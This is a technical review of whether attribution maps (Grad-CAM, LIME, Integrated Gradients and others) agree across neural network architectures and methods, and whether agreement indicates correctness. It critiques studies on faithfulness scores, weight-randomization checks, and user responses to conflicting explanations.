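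The high correlations within architectures are weaker evidence of agreement between heads than they seem. Because the backbones were frozen, all ten heads on a backbone received the same feature maps, and only the weights that Grad-CAM gave to those maps could differ. Suppose a backbone has 100 feature maps of equal variance, any two of which correlate at 0.1. If two heads give the maps unrelated weights, drawn at random between 0 and 1, the resulting heatmaps will still correlate at about 0.97. Real weights can be negative, which would lower this figure, but two heads need not have learned the same thing to reach a correlation of 0.99. The correlation also doesn't show what would happen if someone retrained the backbone, which changed explanations considerably in Watson and colleagues' experiments.

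DenseNet161's lower consistency may come from the choice of layer. The researchers applied Grad-CAM to the last convolution, which in the standard DenseNet161 produces only 48 of the 2,208 feature maps that reach the head. They also removed feature maps from this layer whenever that improved the predictions for the pictures they were about to explain, which eliminated 41% of the maps on average. With so few maps left, changes in the weights affect the heatmap more, and it reflects only a small part of what the head uses.

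Heads that made similar predictions did not reliably have similar Grad-CAM maps. The ten DenseNet161 heads made more similar predictions (a correlation of 0.90) than the ten VGG-16 heads (0.84), but their maps were much less similar. The networks also did not predict ratings more accurately for pictures on which the ten maps agreed. The correlations between map consistency and prediction error were all between -0.14 and 0.10.

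### Authenticity or image quality

People also rated the technical quality of each picture, and these ratings correlated with authenticity at 0.84. A network could therefore predict authenticity fairly well just by detecting blur and distortion. Re Depaolini and Hasson checked for this with a partial correlation, which measures how well the predictions $P$ match the authenticity ratings $A$ after removing what both share with the quality ratings $Q$:

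$$r_{AP \cdot Q} = \frac{r_{AP} - r_{AQ}\,r_{PQ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AQ}^2)(1-r_{PQ}^2)}}$$

For VGG-19, $r_{AP}$ is 0.56 and $r_{PQ}$ is 0.63, so the numerator is 0.56 - 0.84 × 0.63, or 0.03. Quality can explain almost all of this network's success. For Barlow Twins, the numerator is 0.12, and the researchers report a partial correlation of 0.24. They conclude that the two VGGs tracked quality and that the other four backbones also captured something specific to authenticity.

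The contrast is less certain than their significance tests suggest. The tests treat the ten heads as independent observations, but all ten predicted the same 137 or so pictures. With that many pictures, a single partial correlation has a standard error of about 0.09, so the 0.15 for ResNet152 isn't clearly different from the 0.03 for VGG-19. The quality ratings are also noisy, so controlling for them may not completely remove the effect of quality.

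If the VGGs do track quality, that could explain why their maps differ from the others. A simpler explanation for the Grad-CAM result could be grid size, since the VGG maps came from a 14 × 14 grid and the others from a 7 × 7 grid. Pixel masking doesn't depend on that grid, so the correlation of 0.35 between the two VGGs is better evidence that they have something in common, which may be a reliance on quality or just a nearly identical design.

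Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that heatmaps from such networks are weak evidence about how people judge authenticity. Barlow Twins and DenseNet161 predict the ratings equally well, so the ratings can't show which network's maps are closer to what people notice. One network's maps may be right, or each network's may highlight a different cue that people use. Other evidence from people is hard to get. Asking them to mark the parts that look authentic assumes that the cues have a location, and eye movements may just follow whatever stands out. Closer agreement between the maps wouldn't have shown that they match what people notice, because all six networks could have relied on quality.

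### Human gaze and three kinds of network

In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) compared attribution maps with one another and with recordings of where people looked. They used a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a Vision Transformer and Vision Mamba, which reads image patches in sequence and carries a summary forward, somewhat like a recurrent network. The images were photographs of birds, chest X-rays and pictures of faces with different expressions. The table gives average Pearson correlations, which use the values in the maps instead of ranks.

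| Maps compared | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 and Vision Transformer | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-50 and Mamba | 0.16 | -0.01 | -0.04 |
| Vision Transformer and Mamba | 0.16 | 0.00 | -0.03 |
| ResNet-50 and human gaze | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Vision Transformer and human gaze | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Mamba and human gaze | 0.13 | -0.01 | -0.11 |

Stefani and colleagues take the near-zero correlations as evidence that Mamba works on a fundamentally different visual logic. Their experiment can't establish this, because they explained each network with a different method: Grad-CAM for ResNet-50, and two different versions of layer-wise relevance propagation for the Vision Transformer and Mamba. The earlier comparisons showed that two methods can disagree almost completely about the same network. They also trained the networks differently, retraining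 all of ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer but freezing nearly all of Mamba. On X-rays, Mamba was only 64% accurate, compared with 79% and 81% for the others.

Freezing can change the maps by itself. When the researchers froze the backbone of the Vision Transformer, its correlation with human gaze on faces fell from 0.46 to 0.28, with no change in architecture or attribution method. Accuracy also fell, from 98% to 70%. (The paper's discussion of agreement between networks cites -0.11 for Mamba on faces, but that figure is its correlation with gaze.)

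The high correlation between ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer on birds is more informative, because their maps were made with different methods. Some of that correlation only reflects where the bird is in the image. ResNet-50's map resembled human gaze as closely as it resembled the Vision Transformer's map, which does not show that the network and the viewers identify species in the same way. On X-rays, where no single object stands out from the background, all these correlations were low.

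### Grad-CAM on deeper networks and transformers

Using one method for every network avoids part of this problem. In *Is visual explanation with Grad-CAM more reliable for deeper neural networks?*, Qiu, Rivaz and Xiao (2023) applied Grad-CAM to nine networks that detect pneumothorax with similar accuracy (83% to 88%). They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted its average value outside the affected area from its average value inside, but they didn't correlate the maps with one another.

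Depth made no consistent difference. The gap between inside and outside was 0.16 for the ResNet with 18 layers, 0.13 with 34, 0.14 with 50 and 0.18 with 101. The two VGGs scored 0.19 and 0.17, but the three Vision Transformers scored only 0.05 to 0.08, and their maps were more scattered. Qiu and colleagues suggest that transformers draw on context from the whole image, and that they might have needed more training data. The scores also varied a lot between patients, with standard deviations from 0.14 to 0.27.

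The scattered maps may also come from how the researchers adapted Grad-CAM. Many Vision Transformers add an extra element called the class token to the sequence of patches and classify the image from that token alone. After the last attention layer, the patches can no longer influence the class token, so their gradients are zero and a Grad-CAM map computed there is blank. Researchers therefore have to choose an earlier point. Qiu and colleagues used the final block, while *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* used a normalization layer at the end of the network.

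In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or related methods to vision transformers and found that most don't fully describe how they adapted the method. The type of attention also matters. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Grad-CAM maps stayed on the object for several kinds of network but scattered into the background for transformers with linear attention, a faster approximation of ordinary attention.

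Grad-CAM maps from two convolutional networks can also differ for reasons largely unrelated to the image. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) classifies defects on silicon wafers. The DenseNet121 maps showed a blob in the lower left or lower right for most types of defect, while the ResNet-18 maps highlighted a different region. Neither set of maps followed the defects; their average Spearman correlations with the defective pixels were 0.02 and 0.04. If a network's map looks much the same for every wafer, comparing it with another network's map reveals little about how either network classified a particular wafer. Correlating a single network's maps across different wafers would reveal this problem.

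### Features that work for another architecture

In *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures*, Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2023) reach a more optimistic conclusion from a different test. They used one network's attribution map to mask a photograph, keeping the high-scoring parts and suppressing the rest, and then gave the masked photograph to other networks. They generated the maps from EfficientNet-B7 or a Vision Transformer, using either Grad-CAM or Soundness Saliency, which searches for a mask that keeps the network confident when other content replaces the rest of the picture.

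| Map from | Network tested | Accuracy on full image | With Soundness Saliency mask | With Grad-CAM mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet-B7 | EfficientNet-B7 | 78% | 74% | 59% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | EfficientNet-B6 | 76% | 74% | 56% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | EfficientNet-B5 | 77% | 74% | 57% |
| Vision Transformer | Vision Transformer | 90% | 89% | 59% |
| Vision Transformer | EfficientNet-B6 | 76% | 72% | 44% |
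| Vision Transformer | EfficientNet-B5 | 77% | 73% | 43% |

With Soundness Saliency, the image parts selected by the Vision Transformer's map were nearly enough for two convolutional networks to classify the images. Kadir and colleagues conclude that different architectures learn shared features from the same data. Grad-CAM masks caused much larger losses. The Vision Transformer lost 31 percentage points with its own mask, and the EfficientNets lost 32 and 34 with the same mask, so most of the loss came from the mask rather than the change of architecture.

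The experiment lacks a control with random masks that hide the same amount of the photograph. This control is important because a mask that leaves most of the photograph visible would preserve accuracy for any network, even if the attribution map were meaningless. The researchers also didn't test maps from convolutional networks on the Vision Transformer.

Even with that control, the result would be compatible with low correlations between maps. Suppose a photograph shows a dog's head and body, and either one is enough for two networks to recognize the dog. If one network's map highlights the head and the other's highlights the body, the maps correlate negatively, but each network can still classify a photograph that shows only the part highlighted by the other's map. The masking test shows whether a part is enough for a network to classify the photograph, while an attribution map is supposed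 to show which parts the network uses when everything is visible.

Such redundancy is common. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, divided photographs into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that preserve at least 90% of a network's confidence. They found an average of 7 to 13 such sets per photograph, depending on the network, with about six to nine patches in each. A single heatmap can't show that several different sets are each enough to preserve that confidence.

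Jiang and colleagues also used a finer version of the masking test, which they call cross-testing. They reveal a blurred photograph gradually, starting with the pixels that one network's map ranks highest, and record a second network's average confidence $s$ along the way. Because some networks are more confident than others, they rescale it:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{s - b}{t - b}$$

Here $t$ is the second network's average confidence on complete photographs and $b$ is its average confidence on fully blurred ones. The 13 networks tested were similar in size and accuracy, but they formed separate groups for transformers, older convolutional networks, and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. Maps worked better between networks in the same group than between networks in different groups. Training also mattered, as transformers trained partly to imitate a convolutional network moved closer to the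 convolutional group.

These findings don't contradict those of Kadir and colleagues. A network can keep most of its accuracy when shown only the pixels most important to another network, yet be less confident than it would be with its own. Accuracy only measures whether the correct class still scores highest, so it misses smaller losses of confidence.

### Three causes of low agreement

Low agreement between architectures can come from noise in the attribution method, from differences in resolution or layer, or from real differences in the evidence the networks use. Testing each explanation requires a different experiment.

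Noise is the easiest to measure, by rerunning the method on the same network and then on retrained copies. If single maps from one architecture correlate at $r$, then the average of ten maps has a reliability of

$$\frac{10r}{1+9r}$$

In Re Depaolini and Hasson's experiments, the lowest $r$ was 0.78 for Grad-CAM and 0.76 for LIME, so the averages had a reliability of at least 0.97. Variation between the heads could therefore have lowered the correlations between architectures by only about 3%. For pixel masking, however, the researchers used one head per backbone to save computing time and never measured the method's consistency, so noise could partly explain the near-zero correlations.

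Differences in resolution put a ceiling on the correlation. In the study by Stefani and colleagues, the ResNet-50 maps had 14 × 14 cells and the Vision Transformer maps 28 × 28, so each coarse cell covered four fine ones. Let $B$ be the variance of the fine map between these groups of four and $W$ the variance within them. If the coarse map is constant within each group, its linear correlation with the fine map can't exceed

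$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{B}{B+W}}$$

If half the variance lies within the groups, the maximum correlation is 0.71, even for networks that use the same evidence. Averaging every map down to the coarsest grid removes this limit. A better solution is to score the same regions in every network by covering them up, which also avoids choosing a layer. To test how much the layer matters, a researcher can apply Grad-CAM at several layers of one network and check whether those maps differ as much as maps from different architectures.

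Re Depaolini and Hasson's LIME results already meet most of these conditions. LIME scored the same regions of each picture for all six backbones, needed no choice of layer, and was consistent within each architecture, yet the correlations across architectures were low. This is the best evidence in their study that the networks respond to different parts of the pictures, but it is weakened because LIME's linear models explained only 44% to 60% of the variation in the networks' outputs on the altered pictures.

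Averaging the predictions of all 60 networks gave a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, compared with 0.64 for a typical Barlow Twins network, the best single architecture in that experiment. Averaging ten Barlow Twins networks should reach only about 0.67, because their predictions are so similar. This comparison, which uses no attribution maps, also suggests that the backbones contribute different information, although that information needn't come from different places in the picture.

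Even this evidence comes from only one pretrained copy of each of six backbones, so the effect of architecture can't be separated from the effect of each copy's training. A better study would train several complete networks of each architecture and check whether maps from different architectures agree less than maps from separately trained copies of the same architecture.

Cross-testing directly checks whether networks use different evidence, but only if each map works on its own network. If a map fails there, as the Grad-CAM masks of Kadir and colleagues largely did, its failure on another network is weak evidence that the two networks differ. Because the evidence in an image can be redundant, it also helps to run the test in reverse, by deleting the region ranked highest in one network's map and checking whether the other network's confidence drops.

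Images in which the evidence is known would most clearly separate differences between networks from effects of the attribution method. If a single shape determines the label and everything else is random, every accurate network must use that shape, whatever its architecture. The researcher can then score whole shapes, so that differences in resolution matter less, and compare the rankings. Any disagreement about the top shape must come from the attribution method or how someone applied it. For the opposite check, the researcher can train the same architecture on images where a different shape determines the label. A good method should then give different rankings.

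## Whether agreement tracks correctness

Agreement between two attribution methods is good evidence that both are right only if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose that one of an image's $n$ regions determines the prediction, and that each method ranks this region first with probability $p$ and otherwise picks another region at random. If both methods pick the same region, the probability that it is the correct one is

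$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2/(n-1)}$$

With 11 regions and $p = 0.5$, the methods agree on 27.5% of images, and they are right in 91% of those cases.

Now suppose that 40% of the images contain a sharp outline that draws both methods to the same wrong region. Each method must then be right on 83% of the remaining images to be right half the time overall. The methods agree on 82% of images but are right in only 51% of those cases. Agreement has tripled but is now almost worthless as evidence, because each method is still right 50% of the time overall. A correlation between two maps can't distinguish these situations, so researchers need checks that don't rely on a second attribution method.

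### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) calculate a map for a trained network, replace the network's weights with random numbers, and calculate the map again for the same image. The weights contain everything the network has learned, so a map that hardly changes can't be showing what it learned. A high rank correlation between the two maps is therefore a bad sign. In one version of the test they randomize more and more layers, and in another they randomize only a single layer.

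The gradient of a linear function $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ consists of the two weights, so it changes when they do. Replacing weights of 3 and 1 with 0.5 and 2 reverses its ranking of the two inputs. An edge detector, which marks abrupt changes in brightness, doesn't use the weights, so its map stays the same. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies the test to a newer kind of transformer, notes that such a map can still look coherent.

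*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names two methods that are insensitive to the model's weights. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to the weights, with Spearman's rho falling close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

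However, a ranking that stays the same under random weights doesn't always count against a method. For the same linear function at $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, gradient times input gives scores of 30 and 0.1 with the original weights, and 5 and 0.2 with the random ones. It correctly ranks $x_1$ first both times, because $x_1$ contributes more to the output.

The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) demonstrated this with pictures of two objects, such as a shape and a digit, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the relevant object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. Plain gradients also passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer them to guided backpropagation. But in a photograph with one main object, maps from a trained network and a random one may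 both highlight that object because there is little else to highlight.

A low correlation can be misleading too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients, and noise alone would lower the correlation. Passing the test also guarantees very little, because a program that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass by producing a completely new map whenever the weights changed.

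Random networks can provide a useful baseline for between-method agreement. If two methods have a Kendall's tau of 0.60 on a trained network and 0.55 on a random one, nearly all of their agreement comes from the image or from similarities between their formulas, rather than from what the network has learned.

### A shared bias

Suppose a network recognizes seagulls mainly by the smooth sky and water behind them. Suppose also that two attribution methods behave like edge detectors, one responding to brightness changes and the other to colour changes.

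| Region | Contribution to the prediction | Rank by method A | Rank by method B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sky | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Water | 30% | 4 | 4 |
| Wing | 10% | 3 | 3 |
| Head | 6% | 1 | 2 |
| Feet | 4% | 2 | 1 |

Tau is 0.80 between the two methods, but against the true order it is -0.80 for method A and -1 for method B. The maps would also look convincing because both outline the bird. Randomizing the weights would expose the problem, since neither map would change.

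Other shared biases are harder to detect. Suppose a network responds to the darkness of a pixel, so that its output is $1 - x$, and the pixel is black ($x = 0$). Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline both give the pixel a score of zero, yet turning it white would lower the output from 1 to 0. Both methods use the weights, so they could pass the randomization test and still give every black pixel the same wrong score.

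### Tasks with known rules

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, built 21 datasets in which they knew which inputs mattered, then trained small convolutional networks and transformers on them. Each example was a short row of values, and a rule built from AND, OR and XOR determined its label. They count XOR as true when exactly one of its inputs is true. In most rows, some values had no effect on the label. The main results use the roughly 75% of networks that reached perfect accuracy.

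They counted an error whenever a method scored an input needed for the answer below the highest-scoring irrelevant input. These are the average error rates for eight of the 14 methods, with both labels weighted equally:

| Method | Error rate |
| --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 26% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 28% |
| DeepLIFT | 32% |
| Feature Permutation (local version) | 35% |
| Kernel SHAP | 45% |
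| Grad-CAM | 46% |
| Attention | 48% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50% |

Random scores could do much worse than these methods, producing an error 83% of the time with two needed and two irrelevant inputs, for example. The methods' scores therefore do contain information about the rules, but no method was reliable for any type of rule. The figures slightly understate the errors, because the researchers handled negative scores in whichever way gave each method the fewest errors.

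The ranking doesn't match the results of randomization tests. Guided Grad-CAM, which is thought to be insensitive to the weights, performed nearly the best. Grad-CAM, whose maps changed the most when Arun and colleagues randomized their X-ray networks, did much worse. One possible reason is that these rows of values have no outlines, so a preference for edges does little harm.

The methods also tended to fail on the same rules, particularly those with XOR, where the effect of one input depends entirely on the others. If Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM made their errors independently, both would fail on about 12% of examples. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, both would fail on 26%, and agreement between them would be weaker evidence that they are correct.

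Some of the attributions counted as errors may be correct. A network outputs a number and rounds it to a label, so an irrelevant input can shift the number slightly without ever changing the label, as Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge. An attribution that reflects this shift describes the network accurately, even if it departs from the rule.

Their experiments also reveal a problem with tests that delete inputs and retrain the network. They masked every input that scored no higher than the best irrelevant one and trained a new network on what remained. The new networks were on average more accurate than the visible values logically allowed, by 52 percentage points with Grad-CAM's scores and 22 points with Integrated Gradients' scores. Guessing the most likely label explained part of this, but gaps of 21 and 14 points remained. The pattern of masked positions apparently revealed part of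 the answer, so high accuracy after retraining doesn't prove that a method kept the right inputs.

### Insertion and deletion

For networks trained on photographs, nobody knows the correct ranking, so researchers rely on faithfulness scores. Insertion starts from a black or blurred image and restores the pixels in the order of the attribution map, highest first. If $s_i$ is the probability of the class after restoring $i$ of the $d$ pixels, the score is the area under the curve,

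$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} s_i$$

and a high value is good. Deletion starts from the complete image and blacks out the highest-ranked pixels first, so a low area is good.

Two opposite rankings can both achieve the best insertion score. Suppose an image has three regions. Region $a$ alone gives a probability of 0.5, while $b$ or $c$ alone gives 0.1. Adding either $b$ or $c$ to $a$ gives 0.6, but $b$ and $c$ together give 1, as do all three. Restoring the regions in the order $a$, $b$, $c$ gives 0.5, 0.6 and 1, an average of 0.70. The order $c$, $b$, $a$ gives 0.1, 1 and 1, which also averages 0.70. No other order scores higher, and tau between these two is -1.

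Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) state in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that a single ranking is optimal for every number of features only if the best set of each size contains the best smaller set. This example violates that condition because the best single region is $a$, but the best pair is $b$ and $c$. They also trained a network to produce maps that maximize the insertion area. Such maps score well almost by design, so their scores can't show whether the area is a good measure of faithfulness.

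A more practical weakness of deletion is that a half-black photograph looks like nothing the network saw in training. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) tested how much this matters by adding two worthless maps, one of random values and one from an edge detector, to those from 14 real methods. A good score should rank the random map last and the edge detector just above it. The paper checked this for five convolutional networks on each of three datasets, or 15 combinations.

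| Score | Random map last | Edge detector second to last | Average tau between the 15 rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0.24 |
| Insertion into a black image | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 0.35 |
| Insertion into a blurred image | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.43 |
| Small perturbations | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.47 |

On average, the random map even had a slightly better deletion score (0.302) than Grad-CAM (0.310), although both scores varied widely between combinations.

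The last row shows the score that Nieradzik and colleagues propose. They change every pixel by one brightness level out of 255, in whichever direction makes the network less confident in the class, and then undo the changes in the order that the map ranks the pixels. The better the map, the faster the confidence recovers. SmoothGrad came first by this score and the plain gradient second, and they conclude that SmoothGrad is the best method available.

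The score favours gradient methods, however. For such small changes, restoring pixel $i$ lowers the network's loss $L$ by about

$$\frac{1}{255}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

so the best order is roughly the order of the gradients, whatever the network. The success of SmoothGrad and the plain gradient shows that they measure sensitivity to tiny changes. It doesn't show that they identify the parts of a photograph that the network needs.

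Tomsett and colleagues had already questioned the reliability of such scores in 2020. Schwenke and Atzmueller cite them as observing that some methods do well only when the researcher deletes the most important inputs first, and others only when the researcher deletes the least important first.

### Ranking the methods on different networks

The rank correlations in the last column of the table compare rankings of attribution methods instead of rankings of pixels. If the best method for one network is also the best for others, researchers can validate it once and reuse it.

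Including bad methods makes such rankings look more consistent. With 16 maps there are 120 pairs, and at least one of the two worthless maps is in 29 of them. If a score always puts those two last in the same order, all 29 pairs are concordant in every comparison. An average tau of 0.47 over all the maps then corresponds to about 0.30 among the 14 real methods.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* ranked attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and seven transformer or hybrid networks, using 1,000 photographs. The rankings were based on the Pointing Game, which records whether a map's highest pixel falls inside a box around the object. The average Spearman's rho between the networks' rankings was 0.35, with a bootstrap interval from 0.21 to 0.48. It was 0.17 between the ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with linear attention. Grad-CAM ranked first or joint first on the ResNet-50 and last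 on EfficientViT-B2.

The Pointing Game measures whether a map locates the object, which differs from faithfulness because a network may rely on the background. It is also easy, because a random point falls inside the box around the object about 60% of the time. The paper includes a stricter measure, the share of a map's total score that lies within the object's exact outline. On this measure, no method exceeded 0.60, and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of an image, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

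The paper's significance tests make it possible to compare how well the rankings transfer for other scores. For each score it gives a Friedman statistic $\chi^2$, which measures how consistently $m$ networks rank $n$ methods. This equals $m(n-1)W$, where $W$ is Kendall's coefficient of concordance, so the average rho between networks is

$$\bar\rho = \frac{\chi^2/(n-1) - 1}{m-1}$$

With eight networks and the 11 methods that work on all of them, the results are:

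| Score | Average rho between networks |
| --- | --- |
| Concentration of the map | 0.74 |
| Stability under small changes to the image | 0.38 |
| Pointing Game | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | -0.02 |

Both faithfulness scores compare attributions with the change in output when parts of the image are altered, and the rankings they produce transfer worst. Rankings by concentration transfer best, but largely because concentration reflects each method's resolution.

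*Does Explainability Transfer?* describes Faithfulness Correlation as statistical noise because the methods' averages differ much less than the scores of individual images do. But each average covers 1,000 images, so the relevant measure of noise is its standard error, which is about 0.007 given a standard deviation of 0.23. Some averages were as far as 0.085 from zero. The methods may well differ on each network, even though the Friedman test ($p = 0.57$) found no consistent order across networks.

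Different scores can also rank the methods in nearly opposite orders on the same network. On PVT-v2, a transformer that builds image features in stages, SmoothGrad had the best Pointing Game score and the worst Faithfulness Estimate, while the plain gradient had the reverse. The published scores for all 11 methods give a rho of -0.90 between these two metrics, compared with 0.32 on the ResNet-50.

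Differences between networks can come from training as well as architecture. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues ranked 11 methods by six scores on ImageNet and ten medical datasets. They used a ResNet-50, a Vision Transformer and CLIP, whose image network has the same design as the Vision Transformer but was trained to match images with text. SmoothGrad ranked first on the ResNet-50, seventh on CLIP and among the worst on the Vision Transformer. Calculated from the published overall ranks, rho is 0.35 between the ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer, and 0.42 between the two transformers. Without one deliberately crude method that ranked last on all three networks, these values fall to 0.13 and 0.23. In this study, training therefore seems to affect the rankings about as much as architecture does.

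*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* reported more favourable results, with most methods keeping similar ranks across architectures. The two benchmarks with weak transfer don't refute that finding, because they use different scores and methods, but they make it risky to choose a method for a transformer based on tests on a ResNet.

### Stability

Like agreement between methods, a method's stability under small changes to its input is an uncertain guide to correctness. When Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar altered photographs slightly, Grad-CAM was the most stable of four methods in all 12 combinations of dataset and network. Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and LIME followed, in that order. They warn that a method can be perfectly stable and still highlight irrelevant features. For example, a map that always marked the centre of the picture would get a perfect score. In the logic tasks,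 Grad-CAM made far more errors than the less stable Integrated Gradients, although those networks were much smaller and the inputs were not photographs.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar excluded cases in which the predicted class changed, which removed most of their data for some types of change. On average, the prediction survived a 20-pixel shift in only 0.1% of cases. Their survival rates are also inconsistent, because the overall average for ImageNet is given as 63%, but even the highest rates reported for the five types of change average only 41%. The ranking of the methods is probably sound, because it was the same on all three datasets, but comparisons between types of change are doubtful.

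Kowsar and colleagues measured the stability and faithfulness of the same maps and found that neither predicts the other. They measured faithfulness by infidelity, the error in using a map to predict how the output responds to noise. Methods with low infidelity often produced unstable maps.

### Testing agreement directly

Agreement tracked correctness in the experiments by Jabbour and colleagues, where methods that agreed more with permutation importance were generally also closer to the true weights. But permutation importance was nearly correct for those classifiers, which one cannot assume for an ordinary network.

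The logic tasks of Schwenke and Atzmueller would allow a more general test. For each example, a researcher could calculate tau between two methods' scores and record whether each method ranked the needed inputs above the irrelevant ones. If agreement tracks correctness, errors should be rarer where tau is higher. The researcher should make this comparison separately for each type of rule. Simple rules could produce both high agreement and few errors, while XOR could produce the opposite, so a pooled result might only reflect how easy each rule is.

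On photographs, the researcher would have to use a faithfulness score instead of the known inputs, and the choice of score could decide the outcome. Blacking out a black pixel changes nothing, so a deletion test that uses black would confirm the mistake that Integrated Gradients and gradient times input share. Replacing pixels with several colours, or with content from other photographs, would reveal that mistake.

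## What people and algorithms do about disagreement

In the interviews by Krishna and colleagues, 22 of the 25 data scientists (88%) almost always used more than one attribution method on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. All of them worked for American technology or financial companies and already used such methods, so the figures don't describe data scientists in general. With only 25 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 84% figure is about 64% to 95%.

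### Choosing between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also surveyed people online about how they resolve such conflicts. Their paper reports 24 participants in the introduction but 25 in the survey description, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations. Each pair explained one prediction by a neural network trained on COMPAS, using two of the six methods the researchers had compared. In 68% of responses, the participant thought the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Ordinary cases would probably show more disagreement, because for each pair of methods the researchers had picked the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated best.

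Participants who saw any disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0%. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". The most common reason for a choice (33%) was that one method had a better theory or a more recent paper behind it. Other reasons were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition better (32%) and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

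Choosing by intuition is risky. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might be a sign of biased data. If the network did rely on those two features, an auditor would need to see that explanation, but someone choosing by intuition might reject it as implausible. Doctors may also be tempted to reject accurate explanations. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment in which pathologists preferred simple visual explanations that resembled their own diagnostic reasoning. If a network relied on a scanner artefact, an accurate heatmap would not resemble that reasoning.

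Choosing between methods on theoretical grounds can be sensible. One participant distrusted the gradient because it may describe the model only very close to the input, which is a good reason if the question concerns larger changes. The survey didn't state what the explanation was for, so no choice could be right or wrong. Perhaps the best answer came from a participant who said the choice depended on whether one wanted a comparison with a baseline person or a description of the model's behaviour near the input.

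The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules or offered no way to resolve disagreements. This is 12 of the only 14 people who said they encountered disagreement in their own work, and the 95% interval is about 57% to 98%. Seven of the 14 had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or one with well-documented software, five had no answer, and two used a measure such as faithfulness. The personal rules also included judging a method by how well grounded its theory is, and "arbitrary" is too strong a word for that.

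### Showing people a dissenting explanation

A system can show a conflict to the user instead of resolving it. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested this on 178 people who had to decide which of 20 hotel reviews were genuine. Each review came with a linear model's prediction. The model was 87% accurate on the whole dataset, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on 8 of the 20. Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw the words that LIME identified as supporting it. A third group saw that explanation followed by a neural network's opposite prediction, with its own highlighted words. The last group saw one model's evidence both for and against its prediction.

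The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the eight wrong predictions that a participant followed. Overreliance was significantly lower with a dissenting explanation than with a single explanation, and also lower than when one model's evidence for both sides was highlighted. Accuracy didn't change significantly.

This result is less favourable than it sounds. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, participants must have stopped following as many correct predictions as wrong ones. A later comparison with 45 people who had no AI help supports this reading. Agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance), was 0.12 without help and 0.34 with a single explanation, and the dissenting explanation brought it back to about the level without help. Participants had apparently gone back to their own judgement. This didn't lower their accuracy on these reviews,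 because the model was right 60% of the time and people on their own 61%, but it would wherever a model is much better than its users.

The experiment can't show that the second explanation was necessary, because no group saw the second model's prediction without its highlighted words. Learning that another model disagrees might be enough to make people cautious.

Dissenting explanations are also easy to produce. Reingold and colleagues retrained a neural network on one review at a time until its prediction for that review changed. This worked for about 80% of the test reviews, while accuracy stayed near 88%. If a company can produce a model that disagrees with nearly any prediction, the existence of such a model isn't evidence that the prediction is wrong. Disagreement is more informative when the models were trained before anyone saw the case.

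Other experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations help. Reingold and colleagues cite one in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI when people solved mazes. They cite another, which included judging the sentiment of reviews, in which explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. People can check a highlighted path through a maze for themselves. A heatmap is more like highlighted words in a review, because people can't tell by looking at it whether the prediction is correct.

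*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2024 survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and task performance. It also describes a study of 100 people in which larger explanations made users slower and less satisfied. Showing several conflicting explanations side by side would probably have a similar effect.

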